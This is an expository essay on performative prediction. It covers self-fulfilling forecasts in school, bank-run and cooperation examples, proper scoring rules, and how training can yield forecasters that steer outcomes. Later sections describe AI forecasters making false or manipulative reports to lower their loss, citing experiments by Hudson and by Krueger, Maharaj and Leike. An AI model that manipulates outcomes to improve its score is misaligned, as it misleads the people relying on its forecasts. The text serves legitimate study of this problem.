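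His introduction says that such a predictor can pass all bounded tests, but the theorem covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast. One discontinuous test sets c to 1 for forecasts up to 0.5 and −1 for higher ones, and every possible predictor, random or not, has an error of 0.01 on it. The Wisconsin researchers used a test of this kind when they compared students on either side of a cut-off. It would also detect the school's mixture, since 78 percent of students graduate on one side of the line and 73 percent on the other. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes how random forecasts can handle discontinuous tests, but in that setting the forecast and the outcome are drawn separately, whereas here the outcome depends on which forecast is drawn.

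The high loss doesn't depend on the jump, since a steep straight line is enough to make a fixed point the worst forecast, as in the earlier example with a slope of 0.6. If R(p) = 0.5 + 0.98(p − 0.5), a forecaster who announces 0.5 passes every test, including those that jump. But her loss is the maximum of 0.25, while announcing 0 or 1 still gives a loss of 0.01.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, had already shown that a stable model can have the highest performative risk, even when retraining converges to it. In a version of their example, a model θ between −10 and 10 causes the outcome z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. A forecaster who retrains multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so she approaches the stable model at zero. Each refit lowers her loss on the old data, but it also changes the outcome, and her loss on the new data is higher than before. Substituting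 z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ². If she starts at θ = 10, this risk rises from −25 to about −14 after one round and keeps rising toward zero, its maximum.

Miller and colleagues also showed that a stable model cannot be the worst point of the performative risk if the risk is convex. It is convex if the sensitivity is below half the limit in the retraining theorem and the distribution map meets a further condition. That further condition holds whenever the probability of a yes-or-no event is a straight-line function of the model's parameters. For a single forecast under squared loss, the sensitivity condition becomes a slope below one half.

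The slope s also determines how much a forecaster could gain in Perdomo's example. If R(p) = 0.5 + s(p − 0.5), announcing 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, and announcing 0 or 1 gives a loss of (1 − s)/2. The loss at the extremes is 0.01 when s = 0.98, 0.20 when s = 0.6, and 0.40 when s = 0.2, which is worse than announcing 0.5. The loss therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.01 only if the probability of graduating moves almost one for one with the forecast. Few graduation forecasts could affect outcomes that strongly.

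A forecaster can't tell from stability alone whether a better forecast exists. For the event that flips at one half, the stable mixture also has a loss of 0.25, but no forecast has a lower one. Farina and Perdomo leave open the general question of which response functions make stable models optimal.

### Whether a good predictor should steer

Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts are not enough, and that a good predictor "needs to actively steer the data". This follows if the aim is a low squared error, but, as with the lender, squared error takes no account of which outcome the forecast makes more likely. Suppose the event in his example is graduation. Announcing 1 makes 99 percent of students graduate, and announcing 0 makes 99 percent fail. Both forecasts have a squared error of 0.01.

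Perdomo recognizes that the choice of loss matters but sets the question aside. He mentions that a developer could use a loss such as −y, which is lower when more students graduate. Under that loss, announcing 1 would be the only right choice in his example. But it would be right because of its effect on the students, and the same loss would equally favor a badly wrong forecast that made more of them graduate.

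The Wisconsin study gives a practical reason to distinguish a forecast's accuracy from its benefit. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that forecasts using data on individual students were slightly more accurate than forecasts using only data on schools and districts. They argued that the extra accuracy would not improve schools' choice of whom to help, since the simpler forecasts already identified equally suitable students.

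In the school with its cut-off at 75 percent, steering happens to be good for students. The optimal forecast is 75 percent for everyone, so everyone gets help and 78 percent graduate. The loss is 0.1725, compared with 0.1875 for the stable mixture. But the forecaster gains only because 78 percent is further from one half than 73 percent is. In another school, 43 percent graduate without help and 48 percent with it, and students get help if their announced chance is 45 percent or less. Announcing 45 percent gives a loss of 0.2505, and announcing slightly more gives about 0.2455. A forecaster who steers toward the lowest loss would therefore announce slightly more than 45 percent for every student, and none of them would get help.

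## A bank-run forecast with three self-fulfilling answers

In the school with a cut-off, no forecast could come true. But when a forecast makes the event it predicts more likely, there can be several forecasts, each of which would come true if it were made.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

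R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper announces 10 percent, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10 percent. If it announces 90 percent, it frightens enough of them to make the chance 90 percent. Announcing 60 percent would likewise make the chance 60 percent. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated it from real depositors' behavior.

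### Where retraining ends up

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, announces the same probability for all of them and retrains its forecast each round on the share that suffer a run. If it starts at 50 percent, its next forecasts are 47.6, 44.6 and 41.0 percent, and after ten rounds it announces 11.6 percent. If it starts at 61 percent, its forecasts rise, slowly at first, toward 90 percent.

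As in the farm market, each round of retraining multiplies a small distance from a fixed point by the slope of R there. The slope is 0.40 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so retraining moves nearby forecasts toward these two points. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so retraining moves nearby forecasts away. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the chance of a run is always lower than the forecast, and between 0.6 and 0.9 it is always higher. R also rises with the forecast in both ranges, so retraining never moves a forecast past a fixed point. Every starting forecast below 0.6 therefore leads to 0.1, and every one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. The newspaper keeps announcing 60 percent only if it starts there.

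All three fixed points are performatively stable, including 0.6. The farm market's equilibrium was also performatively stable, even though retraining moved away from it. The retraining theorem does not apply here because, under squared loss, it requires the slope of R to be below 1 everywhere, and the average slope between any two fixed points is exactly 1.

Averaging past outcomes, which made the farm office's forecasts converge despite the exploding cobweb, doesn't single out one answer here either. It can converge to any fixed point where the slope is below +1, and both 0.1 and 0.9 qualify. Suppose the newspaper starts at 50 percent and then announces the share of banks that have had a run so far. If the first bank has a run, the newspaper announces 100 percent, and the next bank has a 94.6 percent chance of a run. If the first bank has no run, the newspaper announces zero, and the next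 bank's chance is 8.1 percent. Luck at the first few banks can therefore determine which forecast is correct for all the later ones.

### What the score rewards

Now suppose the forecaster knows R and can announce any probability. If she reports honestly, so that p = R(p), her expected quadratic score is p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 at 0.1, 0.52 at 0.6 and 0.82 at 0.9. If she considers only forecasts that will come true and cares only about her score, she has no reason to prefer 0.1, where the bank is calm, to 0.9, where a run is likely.

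She can do better with a forecast that does not come true. The table also lists the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
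| 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.892 | minus infinity |

Under the quadratic score, the best report is 1, which causes a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.892. The best report that keeps a run unlikely is about 0.03, with an expected score of 0.844. Under the logarithmic score, a report of 1 would incur an infinite penalty if no run occurred, so the forecaster reports about 0.973 instead. That is closer to the actual probability of a run, which is still almost 94 percent.

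The forecaster prefers the run because depositors respond more strongly to changes in her forecast near 1 than near 0. Raising the forecast from 0.9 to 1 increases the chance of a run by 4.6 percentage points, which makes the outcome easier to predict, whereas lowering it from 0.1 to 0 reduces the chance by only 1.9 points.

Suppose the middle fixed point is 0.4 instead of 0.6, so that a lower forecast is enough to start the slide toward a run. The new response function is the mirror image of the old one, so the best report is now zero, which leaves a 5.4 percent chance of a run. Oddly, a forecaster who wants the highest quadratic score therefore makes a run unlikely at the more fragile bank and likely at the sturdier one.

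### Why scores favor extreme fixed points

The low score at 0.6 follows from the definition of a proper scoring rule. For any fixed report p, the expected score S(p,q) is a straight line in the true probability q, because it is an average of the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the rule is proper, the honest report is at least as good as any other, so the honest forecaster's expected score

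G(q) = S(q,q)

is the height of the highest of all these lines at q. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend only upward. G is therefore convex, which means that its value at a point between two others is never higher than the matching average of its values at those two.

The fixed point 0.6 equals 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9, so

G(0.6) ≤ 0.375 G(0.1) + 0.625 G(0.9).

At least one of the outer fixed points must therefore score at least as well as the middle one, 0.6. Under a strictly proper rule, at least one must score higher, so 0.6 can never be the honest answer with the highest score.

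A forecaster might think that the chance of a run is either 10 or 90 percent without knowing which. If she puts a weight of 0.625 on 90 percent, her best report is 60 percent. She could expect a higher score if she knew which probability was right. A forecaster who can choose between fixed points can get the same advantage by making one of the two probabilities true.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of outcomes, the best honest report is never a weighted average of other fixed points. It is extreme only relative to the other forecasts that would come true, so it need not be close to certainty. If the only fixed points were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, then 0.30 would have the best expected quadratic score.

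Convexity does not determine which extreme forecast scores higher. The quadratic and logarithmic scores tie at 0.1 and 0.9 because they treat the two outcomes alike, and an asymmetric rule would break the tie. For instance, the newspaper's owner could add 0.1 to the forecaster's score whenever there is no run. If forecasts had no effect on the outcome, this bonus would not depend on her report, so the rule would still be strictly proper. Because her forecast does affect the outcome here, the bonus raises the expected score to 0.91 for announcing 0.1 but only to 0.83 for announcing 0.9.

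The same bonus changes which report she would make if she could choose freely. A report of about 0.03 now has an expected score of 0.936, compared with 0.897 for a report of 1. A bonus below about 0.056 would not have changed her choice. To set the bonus, the owner therefore has to know R and decide that a calm bank is the better outcome, so the owner is rewarding an outcome as well as accuracy.

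A designer can also introduce an asymmetry by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues designed an exponential scoring rule to keep a forecaster's best report close to a fixed point. Under this rule, the honest score rises with the probability of whichever outcome the designer lists first. The rule therefore favors the fixed point at 0.9 if "run" is listed first and the one at 0.1 if "no run" is listed first.

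### Runs without a forecaster

Economists have studied bank runs for decades as a case where several different expectations can each be self-fulfilling, but in their models no single person chooses which one comes true. The standard model comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example of it.

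A hundred people deposit one dollar each. The bank invests the money in projects that return two dollars per dollar if left to finish, but only the original dollar if the bank stops them early. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises 1.28 dollars to anyone who withdraws early. If only those 25 do so, the bank pays out 32 dollars, the remaining 68 grow to 136, and the other 75 depositors get 1.81 dollars each, which is more than they would have received by withdrawing early.

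If a share f of the depositors withdraw early, each of those who wait receives

2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f) dollars, or nothing if the bank has run out.

This drops below 1.28 dollars when f is higher than 0.5625. If depositors expect less than 56.25 percent to withdraw, those who can wait will do so, and 25 percent withdraw. If they expect more than that, everybody withdraws, and the bank can pay only 78 of them in full. Both 25 percent and 100 percent are therefore self-fulfilling forecasts of f. At exactly 56.25 percent, waiting and withdrawing pay the same, so that forecast could also come true, but any small change in what depositors expect would lead to one of the other two outcomes. Diamond and Dybvig dismiss an equilibrium of this kind as economically meaningless.

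In this model, the bank's projects carry no risk, and the bank fails only because its depositors expect it to. Promising only one dollar for early withdrawals would remove any reason to run, but it would also make the deposit no better than owning the projects directly.

The model does not determine which expectation depositors will hold. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that their expectation may depend on something everyone observes, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". What they observe need not reveal anything about the bank itself.

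### Sunspots and other ways to select an equilibrium

The term "sunspots" is a joking reference to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who tried to explain business cycles by the cycle of spots on the sun, which he thought might affect harvests. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) use the word for any random event that does not affect people's tastes, their possessions or what they can produce. They say that sunspots matter if what people consume nevertheless depends on them.

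For example, suppose that depositors run on days when they see sunspots and stay calm on other days. Anyone who expects a run on every day with sunspots, and on no other day, is always right. These expectations are rational even though sunspots have no direct effect on the bank.

Cass and Shell found that sunspots cannot matter if people agree on how likely they are and can all insure against them beforehand. People who dislike risk will not let their consumption depend on a lottery they can avoid. But even with very well-organized markets, sunspots can matter if some people are born after the spots appear, since nobody can buy insurance before birth.

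In Cass and Shell's simplest examples, sunspots randomize among equilibria that would exist without them, as in the bank example. Another of their examples has only one equilibrium without sunspots and at least one more in which sunspots matter. Shell (2007) writes in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that sunspot equilibria are usually more than a lottery over the equilibria that exist without sunspots. He credits Azariadis's *Self-fulfilling prophecies* (1981) with showing, in a model where people choose how much to work, that sunspots can keep a whole economy fluctuating indefinitely.

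Another answer is learning, which can rule out fixed points such as the 60 percent forecast but often leaves more than one candidate. Diamond notes that both of the bank's equilibria survive small changes in beliefs. A depositor who can wait still won't run if she expects 27 percent of depositors to withdraw instead of 25, and will still run if she expects 97 percent to withdraw instead of everyone.

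A later approach leaves only one equilibrium by giving depositors slightly different information. *Lecture 3* (Narayanan, 2026) teaches Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner's 2005 model as a resolution of the problem. In models of this type, each depositor gets her own imprecise signal of how well the bank's investments are doing. Those with very bad signals withdraw whatever they expect others to do, which gives depositors with slightly better signals a reason to withdraw too, and so on. Similarly, depositors with very good signals leave their money in, which gives those with slightly worse signals a reason to do the same. When the signals are precise enough, the two chains meet, and a run occurs only if the bank's investments do worse than a certain level.

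The argument depends on depositors being unsure what the others have seen. If a forecast is public and prominent, they all know the others have seen it, so it can bring back the multiple equilibria.

### Removing the bad equilibrium

Deposit insurance can change the response function so that only the good equilibrium exists, and the government then doesn't have to influence which equilibrium depositors select. In Diamond's example, the government would promise 1.28 dollars to everyone who withdraws early and 1.81 to everyone who waits, no matter how many withdraw. Waiting is then better for the 75 depositors who can wait, whatever they expect, so 25 percent withdraw after any forecast. This makes R a flat line whose only fixed point is 25 percent.

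If the number of people who need their money early is known, the government never has to pay, because its promise prevents the run. Diamond and Dybvig argue that governments are better placed than private insurers to make this promise because they can raise taxes after the fact, whereas an insurer would have to hold large reserves.

The bank could also threaten to close after a certain share of depositors had withdrawn. Any limit from 25 percent up to the tipping point of 56.25 percent would leave enough money to make waiting worthwhile. But if the number of people who need money early varies from year to year, a bank with a low limit will sometimes turn away people who need it. Deposit insurance avoids this, but it gives depositors less reason to care what the bank does with their money. The model leaves out this effect, and Diamond and Dybvig expect the government would have to regulate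 the bank's risks.

Eliminating every run may not be worthwhile, either. According to Shell, he and James Peck showed in 2003 that the best contract between a bank and its depositors allows some risk of a run when the probability of one is small, but rules runs out when it is large.

If complete insurance kept the chance of a run at 2 percent whatever the newspaper's forecaster announced, 2 percent would be both the only honest forecast and the one with the highest score. Partial insurance might remove the two higher fixed points but leave the chance of a run partly dependent on her forecast, as in R(p) = 0.1 + 0.4(p − 0.1). She could then no longer choose between a calm bank and a likely run, because only a forecast of 10 percent would come true. But she would still score higher by falsely announcing zero, which scores 0.88 instead of 0.82.

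### When the forecast is the signal

A widely believed forecast of a run gives depositors something to coordinate on, as sunspots would. Runs triggered by sunspots are as frequent as sunspots, but the frequency of runs triggered by forecasts depends on how the forecaster's pay rewards accuracy and on the shape of R.

To see how little accuracy constrains her forecast, suppose she announces the probability of a run at Diamond's bank, and depositors who can wait care only about their average payout. If there is no run, waiting pays 1.81 dollars and withdrawing pays 1.28. If there is a run, waiting pays nothing and withdrawing pays about 1 dollar on average, depending on place in line. Waiting is therefore better when the probability of a run is below about 35 percent. If depositors believe the forecast, they will all run if it is higher than that, and only those who can't wait will withdraw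 if it is lower.

The forecaster can announce 0 or 1, and she will be exactly right either way. Both forecasts earn the highest possible score under any strictly proper scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike, so she must choose between them on some basis other than accuracy, which could be trivial. For example, a newspaper that sold a few more copies during a panic would have a reason to predict a panic, and because the prediction would come true, its readers could never find an error in it.

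The forecaster may not need to be widely believed. Diamond points out that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could cause a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, as long as they thought others would withdraw because of it. A depositor who knows the forecast is wrong still gains nothing by waiting while everyone else empties the bank.

This power has limits. The forecast is only one of the signals depositors see, and insured depositors have little reason to react to any of them. The example also starts after people have deposited their money. As Shell notes, people who knew in advance that a run was coming would not deposit, so a forecaster who kept predicting runs would eventually leave the bank with no depositors.

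Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to let a procedure such as retraining settle on a fixed point, because the starting forecast then determines the result and nobody chooses the result to raise a score. This seems reasonable for the newspaper's bank. Runs are rare in most historical data, so a forecaster trained on it would probably start below 60 percent and end up at 10 percent.

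### Forecasts of who will cooperate

Retraining does not always lead to such a harmless result. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts in a game where people decide whether to contribute to a common goal, such as containing an epidemic. Each person starts with some money and can pay part of it to cooperate. If too few cooperate, everyone risks losing what they have.

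In this example, 20 people have one dollar each, and cooperating costs a person 20 cents. If fewer than ten cooperate, everyone faces a 40 percent chance of losing a dollar. A forecaster announces whether each person will cooperate, and everyone believes the forecast. A person then benefits from cooperating only if exactly nine others will. If fewer than nine others cooperate, the group falls short of ten anyway, and if more than nine do, it reaches ten without that person's help.

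If the forecaster announces that nobody will cooperate, nobody does, and the group keeps 12 dollars on average. If she names any ten people as cooperators, those ten cooperate and the others don't, and the group keeps 18 dollars. Each forecast is right about every person. There are 184,756 ways to name ten people out of 20, so almost all the self-fulfilling forecasts lead to success. But a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer them.

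Retraining nearly always leads to the self-fulfilling forecast in which the group effort fails. If the forecaster first names 11 cooperators, each of them sees that ten others are expected to cooperate, decides that the group doesn't need one more, and keeps the 20 cents. The other nine people see 11 cooperators and also do nothing. Nobody cooperates, so the next forecast is that nobody will, and it comes true. If she first names nine, the 11 people she did not name all step in and the nine drop out. She then names those 11, and the effort collapses in the next round. The effort keeps succeeding only if her first forecast names exactly ten cooperators.

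If every number of cooperators from zero to 20 is equally likely in the initial forecast, retraining ends in failure with probability 20/21, or about 95 percent. With 100 people and a threshold of 50, the probability of failure is 99 percent. Góis and colleagues prove that for a broad family of random starting forecasts, the probability of success falls in inverse proportion to the size of the group. Success is more likely with some other starting methods. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin for each of the 20 people, she has a 17.6 percent chance of naming exactly ten as cooperators, the number needed for success.

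The collapse is complete because everyone in this model fully believes the forecast and reacts to it at the same time. Real people would be slower and less certain, and some would cooperate regardless. The result is still a fair objection to treating retraining as neutral. At the newspaper's bank, a wide range of starting forecasts led to the good outcome. In this model, the good outcome can be reached from only one number of cooperators, even though far more self-fulfilling forecasts lead to it than to failure.

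Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to success. Suppose that three people stand in a line, each person's group consists of that person and any immediate neighbors, and a group succeeds if at least two-thirds of its members cooperate. The groups of the people at the ends have two members and need both. The middle person's group has three members and needs two. All three groups succeed only if everyone cooperates, but if the middle person expects both neighbors to cooperate, he won't, because his own group will succeed without him. The only self-fulfilling forecast is that nobody will cooperate. The forecaster can get everyone to cooperate by falsely announcing that everyone except one of the people at the ends will.

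She cannot do this indefinitely in a fuller version of the model, where people trust her less after she has been wrong and more after she has been right. Góis and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a moderately patient forecaster who wants as many groups as possible to succeed. She makes slightly false forecasts that bring about cooperation, until the person in the middle has nearly stopped believing her. Then she forecasts that nobody will cooperate, which comes true and restores her reputation, and she starts again.

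## A forecaster scored on accuracy: what the score rewards and what training teaches

The newspaper's forecaster could raise her score by announcing a probability that would not come true. Even if she avoided such reports, she could choose among three forecasts that would come true. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could prevent the false reports, and how inaccurate the reports can be if no rule does. Their answers assume that she knows R and makes the report with the highest expected score. A model trained to be accurate may not behave like that, so the reports it learns to make may differ from the ones the score rewards most.

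### No proper score makes fixed points optimal

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response function R has that probability as its only fixed point but gives another report a higher expected score. Their proof begins with a world where every forecast comes true, so R(p) = p. An honest forecaster's expected score is strictly convex in the forecast, so some other forecast must score higher than the chosen probability. The proof then changes R so that it pulls every forecast slightly toward the chosen probability, which becomes the only forecast that comes true. If the pull is weak enough, the scores barely change and the other forecast still scores higher.

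For example, let R(p) = 0.6 + 0.9(p − 0.6). The only fixed point is 60 percent, and retraining converges to it from any starting forecast. A forecaster who reports 60 percent has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. If she reports 100 percent, the event happens 96 percent of the time and her expected score is 0.92.

Such cases are the rule rather than the exception. With two outcomes, let G(p) again be an honest forecaster's expected score when the event has probability p. The straight line that gives the expected score of a fixed report touches G at the reported value, so announcing p earns

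S(p, R(p)) = G(p) + G′(p)(R(p) − p),

where G′ is the slope of G. As she raises p, this changes at the rate

G″(p)(R(p) − p) + G′(p)R′(p),

where G″ is the curvature of G and R′ is the slope of R. The first term is the gain from bringing the forecast closer to the probability that it causes. The second is the gain from moving that probability to where honest forecasters score higher, which is steering.

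At a fixed point the first term is zero. If the fixed point lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is also the best report, the second term must be zero, so R or G must be flat there. Under the quadratic and logarithmic scores, G is flat only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues considered smooth response functions drawn at random from a broad class, with any number of outcomes. They proved that, with probability one, no report that gives every outcome a positive probability is both self-fulfilling and optimal.

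The theorem doesn't cover two cases from the bank example. The first is an exactly flat response, such as complete deposit insurance produces, where the honest report is optimal. The second is a report of 0 or 1. At the bank where everybody ran if the forecast was above about 35 percent, both of these reports were self-fulfilling and earned the highest possible score.

### How wrong the best report can be

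Setting the rate of change to zero gives the size of the error at the best report:

p − R(p) = R′(p)G′(p)/G″(p).

Let L_R be the most that the outcome probabilities can change per unit of change in the report. Let L_G be the steepest slope of G and γ the smallest curvature of G. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the error is at most L_R·L_G/γ for any number of outcomes. When L_R is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report is at most L_R·L_G/(γ(1 − L_R)) away from it.

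For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the error is R′(p)(p − 0.5). The lender whose self-fulfilling forecast was 70 percent announced 76.7 percent instead. The slope was 0.2, so this forecast was 0.2 × 0.267, or about five points, above the actual repayment rate. The error cannot exceed half the slope, which is ten points for this lender. It reaches ten points if the fixed point is 87.5 percent, because the lender then announces that everyone will repay and 90 percent do.

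Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the largest possible error for straight-line response functions and found that it equals the limit for slopes up to one half. At a slope of one half, it is 25 points. For steeper slopes it shrinks, because the forecaster announces 0 or 1 and the event's actual probability ends up close to that forecast.

The maximum error is smaller under the logarithmic score, about 22 percentage points times the slope. But an error of less than one point can still matter when the event is rare. Suppose the only fixed point is 1 percent and the slope is 0.2. The best report is then about 0.42 percent, and the event happens 0.88 percent of the time. Someone who bought insurance based on this forecast would face more than twice the announced risk.

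With only two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired. The error depends on the ratio G′/G″, so the designer needs a G whose curvature is large relative to its slope. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere. If the outcome's probability moves by at most half as much as the forecast, K = 50 is enough to keep the error to at most one percentage point.

This accuracy requires very uneven stakes. Under that rule, the penalty for misreporting by a given amount is proportional to e^(50q), where q is the true probability. If a one-point misreport costs the forecaster one cent when the event has a 50 percent chance, it costs her about 42 dollars at two-thirds and almost 5 million dollars at 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such small errors has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They point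 out that a model trained on such a score might forecast well when probabilities are near two-thirds but badly when they are near one half.

With three outcomes, no proper rule can deter the forecaster from inaccurate reports under every response function, even if its stakes are uneven. Here, a forecast is a point in a triangle, and G is a surface above it. The forecaster can move her report sideways along a contour line of G while the response moves the true probabilities uphill. To deter her, the direction of the slope would have to turn quickly along the contour, so that the sideways error lowered her expected score more than the climb raised it. But some contours inside the triangle must be fairly long and bend only gently, so the slope can't turn quickly enough everywhere. As L_R gets smaller, the error a designer must accept shrinks only in proportion to it.

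A much better rule than the quadratic score might still exist. The proof shows only that an error of about 0.013 times L_R is unavoidable when the response is weak, while the limit for the quadratic score with three outcomes is 0.82 times L_R.

To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic score. For each outcome, they randomly drew the five probabilities that would result if the forecaster announced that outcome with certainty. A less certain forecast produced an average of these sets of probabilities, weighted by the probability the forecast gave each outcome. They generated 1,000 such response functions and dropped 52 whose computation took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

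The average distance between the best report and the probabilities it caused was 0.100, as large as the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. In these runs, the general limit exceeded the actual error by about 0.40 on average.

The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the response (0.31). The quadratic score's G is flat where all outcomes are equally likely, so a forecaster near that point has little to gain from steering. The simulated responses were random and strong, and nobody has measured how they compare with real ones, so the average of 0.100 is not an estimate for any actual forecaster.

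### Manipulation with and without error

All of these limits apply to the gap between the forecast and the probability it causes, not to how far the forecaster moves the outcome. In the example with a fixed point of 60 percent, announcing 100 percent raises the chance of the event from 60 to 96 percent, but the forecast is only four percentage points too high.

A forecaster manipulates when she chooses a report for its effect on the outcome. Steering is manipulation to lower her loss, but a newspaper that predicted a panic to sell more copies would also be manipulating. A manipulative report can be inaccurate, like the lender's 76.7 percent, or accurate, as when a forecaster picks a 90 percent chance of a bank run over a 10 percent chance because of the outcome each would cause.

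Readers who see enough cases can detect an inaccurate report, for example by noticing that borrowers with a forecast of 76.7 percent repay only 71.3 percent of the time. They can't detect an accurate manipulation this way, because the forecasts match the outcomes. They would have to know which other forecasts would also have come true, and why the forecaster did not make one of those. The exponential score removes nearly all of the error, but it leaves the forecaster just as free to choose among forecasts that would come true, since it still favors one fixed point over the others.

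A forecaster can also make errors or influence outcomes without manipulating anyone. It may make errors out of ignorance. The newspaper whose retraining settles at 10 percent keeps depositors calm, but it did not choose the forecast for that reason.

### Training that compares forecasts on the same outcomes

Whether training produces a forecaster who steers depends largely on how the trainer compares one forecast with another. For example, the table gives the squared loss of each of the lender's two forecasts, depending on which one the lender announced to the applicants.

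| Forecast to evaluate | Loss if the lender announced 70 percent | Loss if the lender announced 76.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 0.2100 | 0.2047 |
| 76.7 percent | 0.2144 | 0.2073 |

Within each column, both forecasts are scored on the same borrowers, and 70 percent has the lower loss. But if each forecast is scored on the borrowers who heard it, 76.7 percent has the lower loss, at 0.2073 against 0.2100. A trainer who always compares forecasts within a column doesn't reward steering, because anything that makes the outcomes more predictable helps both forecasts.

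Retraining makes this kind of comparison, since each refit uses the data that the last model produced. So does ordinary gradient training. The model announces p, an outcome occurs, and the trainer adjusts p in the direction that would have improved the score for that outcome. On average, this adjustment is proportional to

G″(p)(R(p) − p),

which is the first term of the rate of change above without the steering term. The forecast rises when the event happens more often than forecast and falls when it happens less often. At the lender's 70 percent the adjustment is zero, even though a slightly higher forecast would have a lower loss on the borrowers who heard it.

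With two outcomes and small enough steps, the choice among strictly proper scores affects only how fast the forecast moves, while R and the starting point determine where it ends up. At the newspaper's bank, a bonus of 0.1 for every day without a run was enough to make a knowledgeable forecaster prefer a calm bank. The same bonus would have no effect on gradient training, because for any given outcome the bonus is the same whatever the forecast was.

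Some no-regret algorithms also lead to fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with a rival who knows the probability R(p) that each forecast p causes, but not the outcome. Her regret is the amount by which the rival outscores her on the outcomes that her own forecasts produced. Under the quadratic score, her expected regret in each round is the squared distance between her forecast and R(p). If R is continuous, her average regret therefore goes to zero exactly when her average error does. Even then, her forecasts could alternate between the bank's fixed points forever.

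This result depends on how regret is defined. In 2022, Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues compared the forecaster with rivals, judging each rival by the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. Under this definition, a forecaster can have low regret only if its reports approach the performatively optimal one.

A prediction market can have a similar effect if no trader holds much of the capital. Suppose the announced probability is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and each trader receives a proper score for her own forecast. A trader with one percent of the capital has one percent of the influence on the announced probability, so the limit on her error is a hundred times smaller. If the lender's forecast came from a market of ten traders with equal capital, the announced probability would be 70.5 percent instead of 76.7. With a hundred such traders, it would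 be 70.05 percent.

If one trader is large, the announced probability may be wrong even though the small traders' forecasts are nearly right. Someone who wanted the true probability should then use the small traders' forecasts instead of the market average. But if everyone did so, the outcome would no longer respond to the average.

None of these methods compares one fixed point with another. But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning may not converge, and that a model may behave differently after training even if training rewarded the right thing.

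### Training on the outcomes that each forecast causes

A trainer can also use reinforcement learning. The trainer publishes each forecast the model tries, scores it against the outcomes it caused, and makes higher-scoring forecasts more likely in future. Oesterheld and colleagues note that two common methods, policy-gradient training and Q-learning, lead to the performatively optimal report. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of forecasts that scored well, while Q-learning estimates the average score of each possible forecast and picks the highest.

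*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) demonstrated steering in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A neural network predicted the outcome of each action, and a simulated decision maker favored the actions with the best predicted outcomes. The training gradient included the effect of the predictions on this choice. Predictions for the action the decision maker took became very accurate. But predictions across all eight actions got much worse after an early improvement, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The false predictions were leading the decision maker toward actions whose outcomes were easy to predict.

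Hudson took a network that already steered and continued training it without the steering term in the gradient, and the network steered less. The experiment shows that the term has the effect the theory predicts, but Hudson had added the term deliberately.

Steering could also return without anyone intending it. Suppose a publisher trains twenty forecasters by ordinary gradient steps, assigns each to a different city, and each month replaces those with the worst records with copies of those with the best. Each training step ignores the forecast's influence, but the monthly comparison judges forecasters on different outcomes, which their own forecasts partly caused. It therefore favors any forecaster that has made its city more predictable, even by accident.

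### The experiments of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this kind of selection is enough to produce steering. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly varies the copies' settings.

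In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected loss at that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the first number's entire variance from the next step's loss. The researchers counted a learner as failing if it used this trick.

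Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never used the trick. Learners trained with population-based training often used it if the population was large, because a large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to use the trick, and selection then copies that learner.

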